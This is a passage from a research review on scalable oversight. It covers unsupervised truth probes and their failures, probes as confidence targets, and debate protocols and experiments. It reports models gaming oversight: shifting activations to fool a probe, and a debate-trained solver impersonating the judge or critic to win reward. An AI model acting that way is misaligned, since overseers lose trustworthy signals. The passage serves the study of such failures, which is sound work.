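An overseer who can't check the answers also doesn't know how many of the claims are true. CCS and PCA did much worse when every solution in the unlabelled training set was right than when right and wrong solutions were evenly mixed, but they did as well as usual or better when every solution was wrong. The normalization step can explain the first result. If all the claims are right, every version ending in "true" is a true statement and every version ending in "false" is a false one, so subtracting the two averages should remove the difference between true and false statements along with the difference in the final word.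 By the same reasoning, a set of entirely wrong solutions should also have caused trouble. Canavan and colleagues call it surprising that it didn't, and have no explanation.

### Questions without an answer

For their third test, run on Llama 3.1 70B, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgements, such as a claim about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. They wanted the methods to give very high scores to correct solutions, very low scores to incorrect ones, and intermediate scores to the political claims, which have no correct answer.

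The researchers used AUROC to score each method's ranking of the mathematics solutions. For confidence, they calculated how much of the variation in all the scores came from within the mathematics:

share = ½ × Var(mathematics) / [½ × Var(mathematics) + ½ × Var(politics) + ¼ × (difference between the two averages)²]

Here Var is the variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Suppose half of the mathematics scores are +1 and the other half −1. The share then depends on the political scores as follows:

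| Political scores | Share from mathematics |
|---|---|
| All 0 | 100% |
| Half +0.5, half −0.5 | 80% |
| Half +1, half −1 | 50% |
| All +2 | 33% |

Several methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics, but every one without full labels had a share below 60 percent. If the political and mathematics scores have the same average, a share that low means the political scores spread at least 82 percent as widely as the mathematics scores. A reader who took the scores as confidence would conclude the model was almost as sure about gun rights as about mathematics.

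The last row of the table suggests that a low share does not always mean this. A method can also get a low share by giving all the political claims a similar score far from the middle. CCS failed in this way, mainly separating the examples by source. The method in which the model rereads its own labels was more plainly overconfident. It ranked the mathematics well but gave political claims equally extreme scores.

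A probe trained with full labels, including a target of 50 percent for each political claim, did well, so the model's activations held enough information to separate the two kinds of claim. The probe may have needed only to recognize the topic, however. CCS could not learn to give 50 percent for political claims from its own loss, because that output has the highest loss of any consistent answer.

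### Combining probes and adding easy labels

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to combine many probes, in case truth is a less prominent feature. They added up the scores from up to 256 random directions, or from up to 256 PCA directions.

They weighted the probes in two ways. Consensus weighting adds probes to the ensemble one at a time, reversing any that disagree with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples. This finds what most of the probes have in common, which could again be the distraction. The second method favours probes that do well on the labelled number comparisons. With their settings, a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the easy task gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6.

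The second remedy trains a single probe to minimize the sum of two losses, the CCS loss on the unlabelled hard questions and an ordinary loss on the labelled easy ones. The easy labels should rule out features that have nothing to do with truth, and the CCS loss should keep the probe relevant to the hard questions.

Both remedies helped in some cases. Combinations of PCA probes were the only methods that matched factual accuracy better than political leaning when the prompt specified accuracy. On the news comments, however, both these combinations and the mixed training still tracked toxicity at least as closely as the feature specified in the prompt. Neither remedy raised the share above 60 percent on the test with political claims, and one of the combinations also became worse at ranking the mathematics.

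Canavan and colleagues stress that such failures would go unnoticed in practice. They could measure the failures only because they had the correct labels for every test. On a task that no one can check, a probe for truth and a probe for political leaning would both return confident, consistent answers.

### What probes find in a forecaster

Probes trained with labels can show whether a model's activations contain better information than its stated confidence, although an overseer could not train them on questions that can't be checked. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues tested this in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), using Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to forecast events. They trained probes on the model's activations to predict whether each forecast would prove correct, using questions that Chandak and colleagues had made from the news.

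On 3,020 forecasts, the probe's calibration error was 0.044, against 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. The model was right 70 percent of the time when it stated about 93 percent confidence, and 44 percent of the time when it stated about 75 percent. The probe was also better calibrated than the model's stated confidence on news from two other sources, though its error rose to 0.064 and 0.140.

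This doesn't yet show that the activations held more information than the stated confidence. The probe and the stated confidence had almost identical AUROCs, about 0.76. The probe had also been trained on thousands of outcomes, and a simple correction fitted to the same outcomes, turning "93 percent" into "70 percent", might have done as well. Sarfati and colleagues made that comparison on mathematics, using a Qwen model already trained for calibration. The corrected confidence had a slightly lower error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), though the probe ranked answers better.

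Better evidence comes from two models without special training in forecasting:

| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe | ECE, stated | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.691 | 0.783 | 0.255 | 0.102 |

A correction that only rescales confidence can't raise AUROC, because it leaves the order of the answers unchanged. The researchers also removed cases where the model had already written its answer or probability in its reasoning, since the probe could have picked it up there. The probe's advantage in AUROC was then 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air, slightly larger than before. For GLM-4.7-Flash it shrank to 0.055, with a margin of error that included zero. At least one model therefore contained information about its own reliability that its stated forecasts did not convey.

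On the Eternis model, two types of probe were equally good at separating right forecasts from wrong ones but differed in calibration. Probes that gave more weight to some words than others were overconfident, while probes based on how activations vary together across the text were much better calibrated. Even when a probe is trained with labels, then, the scale of its output depends on its design as well as on the information in the model.

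The probes also responded to evidence that the model's written reasoning left out. The researchers removed one news article at a time from the prompt. This clearly moved the forecast in 460 cases, and in 107 of those the written reasoning did not measurably change. The probe's output moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5 percent of these 107.

### Teaching a model to state what a probe reads

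If a probe gives better probabilities than the model states, the overseer can train the model to state the probe's number. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. They first trained a probe on 10,000 trivia questions with known answers, reading the activations between the end of the model's reasoning and the start of its answer. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

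| Questions | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, as in training | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The EntityQuestions result is impressive because the probe stayed well calibrated even though accuracy was far lower than in training. The SimpleQA result is weaker than it looks, because a probe that gave every answer a confidence of zero would have had an ECE of 0.066.

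The researchers then sampled 20 responses to each training question, scored each with the probe, and replaced every confidence figure in the text with the probe's score. In one example, the model had said with 85 percent confidence that York was the first British city to be a European City of Culture, which is wrong. The edit kept the answer but lowered the confidence to 66 percent. A second model discarded responses whose wording no longer fitted the new number. Finally, the researchers trained the base version of the original model to imitate the edited responses.

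The trained model needs no probe. Its ECE was 0.024 on TriviaQA and averaged 0.113 on the other three datasets, down from the original model's average of 0.542 on those three. Training on the more usual target, the share of sampled answers that were correct, worked less well. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's score is easier to learn because it contains only what the model's activations already encode.

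The link between activations and words may not form without this kind of training. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that models represent how likely they are to be right and the confidence they will state along perpendicular directions, so a change in one need not affect the other. On this view, the stated confidence is poor because the model doesn't use the information it has.

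The probe mostly learned which questions the model can answer. Among several answers to the same question, it ranked a right answer above a wrong one only about 65 percent of the time, and choosing the answer with the highest score did about as well as a majority vote. Its probabilities also did not carry over from factual questions to mathematics, where it still ranked answers usefully but gave the wrong probabilities. An overseer who trained the probe on trivia and used it to set targets for open scientific questions would be relying on probabilities that were wrong even on school and competition problems.

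### What a training target would need

Replacing the labelled probe with a CCS probe would remove the need for graded questions, but the model would then learn to state whatever feature the CCS probe had found, on a scale that favours certainty. Before using any probe as a target, an overseer would want evidence that it follows truth when truth and opinion differ. The overseer can test part of this without an answer key by adding random words, or opinions that the prompt openly describes as random, to uncheckable questions and checking that the probe's output doesn't change. But this test covers only the distractions that someone thought to add, and it would not catch a probe that tracks what well-informed people generally believe.

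Hiding known answers from the trainer also gives a harder test of a probe. On questions that human overseers usually get wrong, a probe trained without the answers should still score the correct answers higher. The test should check whether the probe's scores match how often it is right on those questions, and how it behaves on questions that have no answer.

Even a good probe can stop working once a model trains against it. Suppose a model states 90 percent confidence while a probe reads 60 percent, and the overseer penalizes the squared difference. Training can remove the penalty by lowering the stated confidence to 60 percent or by shifting the activations until the probe reads 90 percent. If the probe is linear, a shift along a single direction is enough, and it may hardly affect the rest of the network. After such a shift, the two numbers would agree in every training record, but the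 probe would have lost the information that made it useful.

The danger is greater when the probe's reading is the reward. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes this way in reinforcement learning to get models to hallucinate less and correct their errors, and reports that probes are an efficient alternative to outside evaluators. Suppose half of a model's claims are true, and a probe gives a high reading to 90 percent of the true ones and 10 percent of the false ones. Then 90 percent of the claims with a high reading are true. If training teaches the model to write false claims that get a high reading half the time, that share falls to 64 percent, while the average reward rises. Models learn to win over human evaluators by the same process.

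Xi and colleagues largely avoided this problem. Their probe scored the responses before training began, and the new model learned by imitation, so training did not reward it for changing the activations the probe would read. In reinforcement learning, an overseer could run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model while that copy processes the new model's text. The new model could not alter the copy's activations directly, but it could still learn to write text that misleads the copy. The overseer could also keep a second probe out of training and regularly check both probes against fresh labelled questions. A growing gap would be a warning, although two probes trained on similar data might fail together.

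Sarfati and colleagues leave open whether teaching a model to state its internal confidence would strengthen or weaken the signal their probes detect. Researchers could test this by training a model on a probe's scores, fitting a new probe to the trained model, and comparing the two probes on questions not used to fit either probe.

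## Can debate give probabilities that a weaker judge can trust?

In a debate, two AI models argue about an answer in front of a judge who knows less than either of them. This helps the judge reach better verdicts on some tasks. In one version, a model also assigns probabilities to the parts of an argument, and its opponent bets against them. The theory behind this version is encouraging, but the first attempt to train language models this way did not produce calibrated probabilities.

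### One disputed step at a time

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 for questions that people can't judge directly. One model defends an answer, another attacks it, and training rewards whichever convinces the judge. Ideally, the debaters narrow their disagreement to one small step that the judge can settle, so the judge never has to follow the whole argument.

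Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a large change to a computer program. A critic says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The change's author traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a step that calls a software library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that it describes a different version from the one in use. The judge then only has to look up which version is installed.

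Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a judge with limited computing power could, in principle, settle much harder problems by judging a debate than it could solve alone. But their proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so they can always find the flaw in a false argument.

Such a debate ends in a verdict, but an overseer could also use it to train a model's stated probabilities, by scoring them against the verdict or against a probability that the judge gives after the debate. For this to work, the debate has to convey the debaters' information to the judge, and a judge can be well calibrated without that information. Suppose half of a set of claims are true and the model knows which, but the judge can't follow the arguments and always says 50 percent. The judge is perfectly calibrated, yet a model scored against the judge's probabilities gets its best score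 by hiding what it knows and saying 50 percent too.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes described what researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem, which can arise when the debaters' abilities are limited. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into many parts, only one of which is false, so that neither debater can find the false part.

For example, a debater might claim that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows both debaters that the number is not prime, but it does not reveal the factors. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which one without factoring the number, and that is too hard for either debater.

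The same thing can happen with an argument that holds only if all 100 of its steps are true. The table shows three things the debaters might know.

| What the debaters know | Chance that each step is true | Chance that the whole argument is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one step is false, and it could be any of them | 99% | 0% |
| There is a 50% chance that exactly one step is false | 99.5% | 50% |
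| Each step has a separate 1% chance of being false | 99% | 37% |

A judge can therefore be nearly certain of every step and still seriously doubt the whole argument. The first and third rows have the same probability for each step but different probabilities that the whole argument is sound, so the step probabilities alone don't determine the probability for the whole.

In the first row, a critic can only pick a step at random. The judge will find that step true 99 times out of 100 and so rule for the wrong side. A model scored against these verdicts would learn to give a false argument a probability of 99 percent.

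### Betting against an estimator

Brown-Cohen and colleagues address this with prover-estimator debate. One debater, the prover, makes a claim and splits it into parts. The other, the estimator, only has to give probabilities for the parts, not find the false one. The prover then bets on which probabilities are wrong.

Suppose twelve studies have tested a drug, and eight of them are sound and found that it works. The prover claims that more than half of the twelve are sound and favourable, and the judge has time to check one. A short debate would go like this:

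1. The prover says the claim is true. The estimator gives it a probability, say 20 percent.
2. A random draw says "true" with a probability of 20 percent. If the draw matches the prover's answer, the prover earns 1/16 of a point.
3. The prover says whether 20 percent is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into twelve parts, one per study.
4. The estimator gives a probability for every possible combination of answers to the twelve parts.
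5. A second draw picks one combination, which makes the whole claim true (1) or false (0). If the prover said "too low", it earns a quarter of the difference between this number and 0.2. If it said "too high", it loses that amount.
6. The prover picks one study to dispute and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too low or too high.
7. The judge checks that study. The prover earns or loses the full difference between the judge's answer (1 or 0) and the estimator's probability.

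The estimator loses whatever the prover earns. In a longer debate, steps 3 to 6 repeat on smaller and smaller claims, with higher stakes each time.

In this example, the estimator's 20 percent is 80 points too low. If it then gives honest probabilities for the studies, they imply that the whole claim is true, and the prover earns 0.8/4 = 0.2 in step 5. The estimator could instead give probabilities consistent with 20 percent. The claim fails only if at least two of the eight favourable studies are bad, so an 80 percent chance of failure means at least 1.6 bad studies on average. At least one of the eight must then have a probability 20 points too low, and the prover picks that study and earns 0.2 from the judge's check.

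With the average payment from step 2, the estimator loses about 0.21 either way. If it had given honest probabilities throughout, it would have lost only 1/16, or about 0.06.

### What the theorem guarantees

By the first half of the main theorem, an honest prover earns at least a certain amount on average, whatever the estimator does. This minimum is 1/16 in the example. The result requires that the prover know the answer to every part and that the argument not depend too heavily on any few parts.

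The second half is that for any prover, there is an estimator with not too much more computing power that limits the prover's average earnings. The limit is the same amount multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small error. A prover therefore earns the most by being right. Under somewhat stronger conditions, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that at equilibrium the prover answers more than a 1 − 5ε share of the questions correctly, where ε is a small number that takes more computing power to reduce. If ε is 1 percent, the prover is right on over 95 percent of the questions.

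The second half applies even to obfuscated arguments. In the 100-step argument with one hidden flaw, the estimator can give each step a 99 percent chance of being correct. If the prover bets that this is too low for some step, it gains 0.01 points 99 times out of 100 and loses 0.99 points the other time, so it earns nothing on average.

The bets also encourage a form of calibration. If claims that the estimator gave 60 percent were true 80 percent of the time, a prover that noticed could earn an average of 0.2 per full-stakes bet by always saying "too low". The estimator can therefore avoid such losses only if it is calibrated on every group of questions that the prover can recognise and bet on. The bets don't penalise it in this way for errors that the prover can't detect.

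However, the theorem shows only that a suitable estimator exists. The proof constructs it by repeatedly comparing its probabilities with the true answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody could do this in practice, so training would have to find such an estimator through play. The bound on the estimator's computing power includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each split. That factor is 512 for three parts but about 69 billion for the twelve studies, so a practical debate might have to split claims into two or three parts at a time.

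The first half of the theorem also assumes that the prover can answer the question and all its parts, so the prover's honest probability would be close to 0 or 100 percent. But an overseer most needs a good probability when neither model can answer the question. The second half still limits a prover's reward on such a question, but it doesn't guarantee that the estimator's opening probability reflects all the information available to the two models.

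### When every step has to hold

The condition on the argument is called stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. In the drug example ρ is 4, because if two of the eight favourable studies, picked at random, were bad, the claim would certainly fail even though each study had only a 25 percent chance of being bad. In the 100-step argument ρ is 100, because a 1 percent chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to fail.

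An honest prover can lose if its argument is unstable. Suppose all 100 steps are true, but the estimator assigns 0 percent to the whole argument and 99 percent to each step, as if exactly one step were false and each was equally likely to be the false one. These probabilities are consistent with each other, and each step's probability is only one point too low. With the stakes from the drug example, the prover can earn at most 0.01, well below the guaranteed 1/16.

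The protocol rejects this argument because the debaters can't distinguish it from one with a hidden flaw. Rejecting a correct argument is safer than accepting a flawed one, but the protocol rejects many correct arguments this way. Splitting the argument into nested halves hardly helps, because each split has a ρ of 2 and it takes seven rounds to reach single steps, which multiplies to 2⁷ = 128. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give computer-checked proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and use debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

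The first version of the protocol, from June 2025, had an error in its main theorem. That version defined stability using conditional probabilities, which depend on the answers to other parts. The corrected version, from July 2026, uses each part's overall probability.

### A newer protocol without probabilities

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of arguments without asking either debater for probabilities. The first debater splits the claim into parts and answers every part. The second debater doesn't need to know which part is false. It objects if the argument is too sensitive to errors, and otherwise picks a part at random, with the odds set by how much the conclusion depends on each part.

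In the drug example, a dishonest debater must give a false answer on at least a quarter of the studies it calls favourable, so a random check has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching it. After 16 independent debates, its chance of escaping every time is at most about 1 percent. With three levels of splitting, the chance of catching it in a single debate is at least 1 in 64, and reaching the same confidence takes about 290 debates.

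This guarantee holds for every question, whereas the earlier one holds only on average. Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. An overseer could turn the verdicts into a probability, but the result depends on the overseer's initial estimate that the claim is true. Sixteen wins in a row raise an estimate of 50 percent to at least 99 percent, and an estimate of 10 percent to about 92 percent. This calculation assumes that an honest debater never loses and that the judge's checks are always right.

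Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it uses the judge only to answer questions. For an argument with 100 different steps that must all hold, a checker that is right 99 percent of the time needs at least 98 of the judge's answers, so debate saves hardly any work.

### The first test on language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on prover-estimator debate, using multiple-choice questions about long passages. The prover and the estimator both started as a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and larger models checked the smallest claims in place of a human judge. They trained the estimator directly on its Brier score against the larger models' labels, which should have been easier than learning from the prover's bets.

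It still did not become reliably calibrated. Its Brier score fluctuated throughout training, and its accuracy stayed around 60 percent. The prover barely changed from its starting state and mostly lost points. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did not clearly improve either.

Guan and Hou call the failure structural rather than a result of small scale, but their experiments can't establish this. In their sample transcript, the prover's parts had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator gave every part a probability near 50 percent. A more capable model might do better at both. The debates were also short, and none tested a deliberately hidden flaw, so they provide little evidence about obfuscation.

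### Does debate make judges more accurate?

Early experiments had mixed results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates about a story did not help judges. Debate did better in 2023, when Michael and colleagues let human debaters quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found a benefit in a similar set-up with AI debaters. In a 2024 study without hidden texts, Kenton and colleagues found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

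Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They tested five pairs of models on programming and visual logic puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model proposed and criticised solutions, and the weaker one judged them. Hearing a critic as well as the proposer improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs, where the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers. It made no difference in the other two. Further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable benefit. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs.

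*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, and each judge chose between two statements before and after reading a debate.

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
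| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People improved significantly after a debate but not after hearing a single model argue for one answer. They started below 50 percent partly because the researchers made sure that about half of them had a false belief about the topic. The final figure represents 53 right answers from 92 judges, which is not clearly better than chance. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3 percent. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were statistically significant, but Claude's decline was not.

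### How confident are the judges and the debaters?

Few of these studies measured judges' calibration. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo read the transcripts, then converted its next-word predictions into probabilities. The model was consistently overconfident, but human judges were not. Khan and colleagues expected the base version of GPT-4 to be better calibrated but couldn't use it because it always chose the first answer.

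In Carro and colleagues' experiment, human judges who were more confident after the debate were right more often. Across the debate and group discussion conditions, 61.3 percent of individual verdicts after the debate were right, compared with 75 percent of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. If the confidence ratings were probabilities, these most confident judges would be overconfident by at least ten points. But the scale ran from "not at all" to "extremely" confident, so a rating of 85 need not mean an 85 percent chance of being right.

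The debaters' own confidence is even less reliable. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) reports that models put their chance of winning at about 73 percent on average. When exactly one side wins, the average should be 50 percent, so the overseer can detect this overconfidence without knowing who was right. College debaters in a 2007 study averaged about 65 percent, though their estimates varied much more than the models' did.

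An overseer could train this overconfidence away by scoring each debater's forecast against the judge's verdict. That would make the debaters better at predicting the judge, but not necessarily better at knowing which answer is true.

### When the judge's probability becomes the reward

In an earlier step towards using debate in training, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) first trained a calibrated judge and then trained models to win debates in front of it (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*). The judge became more accurate as the debaters improved. One of the researchers explains in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that they chose this design because an AI judge in earlier work had believed a lone adviser about 90 percent of the time.

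Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, estimated the judge's probability from how often it accepted a solution, and used that as a reward. Gemini 2.5 Flash both solved mathematics problems and played the critic. A smaller Gemini model judged each solution eight times. If it accepted the solution six times, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

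Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions included text impersonating the judge or critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts tracked correctness for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when the reward was based on the correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more for an overseer without labels because it didn't need to know when to stop training.

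But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. With no length limit, it won almost every debate by writing a lot, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. In another test, they used the correct answers to reward the critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict. The critic learned this only slowly, although the same model quickly learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) used the judge's probability more directly, though without training a model. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had a weaker model give the probability that each was right. Picking the solutions with the highest probabilities raised accuracy by about 20 points on visual puzzles but lowered it on programming problems, where the judge preferred convincing mistakes. Adding a critic removed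 this effect. Choosing the most damaging of many critiques did not clearly help further.

Neither experiment tests whether the judge's probabilities are calibrated. Without a critic, the judge picks the solution it scores highest, so scores of 99, 98 and 97 percent lead to the same choice as 60, 50 and 40. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the solver didn't state a confidence, and its reward rose with every extra vote whether or not its answer was right. To train calibration, the overseer would have to ask the model for a probability and score it against the judge's answer with a proper scoring rule.

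### How far do verdicts follow the truth?

A model trained this way would become calibrated to the verdicts, as with any other overseer. Suppose judges are right 57.6 percent of the time, as people were after the debates in Carro and colleagues' experiment, and are equally accurate on true and false claims. The model's best report would then be 57.6 percent for a claim that is certainly true and 42.4 percent for one that is certainly false, and its reports for all other claims would have to fall between these two numbers.

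Debate can still bring the judge's verdicts closer to the truth. If a critic cuts the judge's rate of accepting false claims by ten percentage points and changes nothing else, the best report for a claim with a 30 percent chance of being true falls by seven points, since 70 percent of such claims are false. This brings the report closer to 30 percent if the judge was too lenient. Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that a critic can also slow the rise in these errors during training, at least in mathematics.

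The theory explains how small judgments can settle large questions, but it assumes those judgments are correct. Debate ends with a check from outside the two models, unlike schemes that score models by one another's reports. However, both protocols treat the judge's answer at this last step as the truth, so any misconception that affects the answer carries over into the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error as an open problem.

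The theory also assumes that the judge's answer to a given small question doesn't depend on how the debaters argued, but real judges' answers do. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories and found that manipulative styles of argument moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. The researchers had kept only manipulations that swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect might be smaller in ordinary debates.

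Debate also does not reliably correct judges who start out wrong. When Carro and colleagues instructed AI judges to hold false beliefs about a topic, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5 to 20.2 percent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1 to 8.1 percent. Suppose a model can identify the right answer with certainty and has information about Claude's false belief. If it were scored against Claude's verdicts, it would score best by giving the right answer a probability of about 8 percent.
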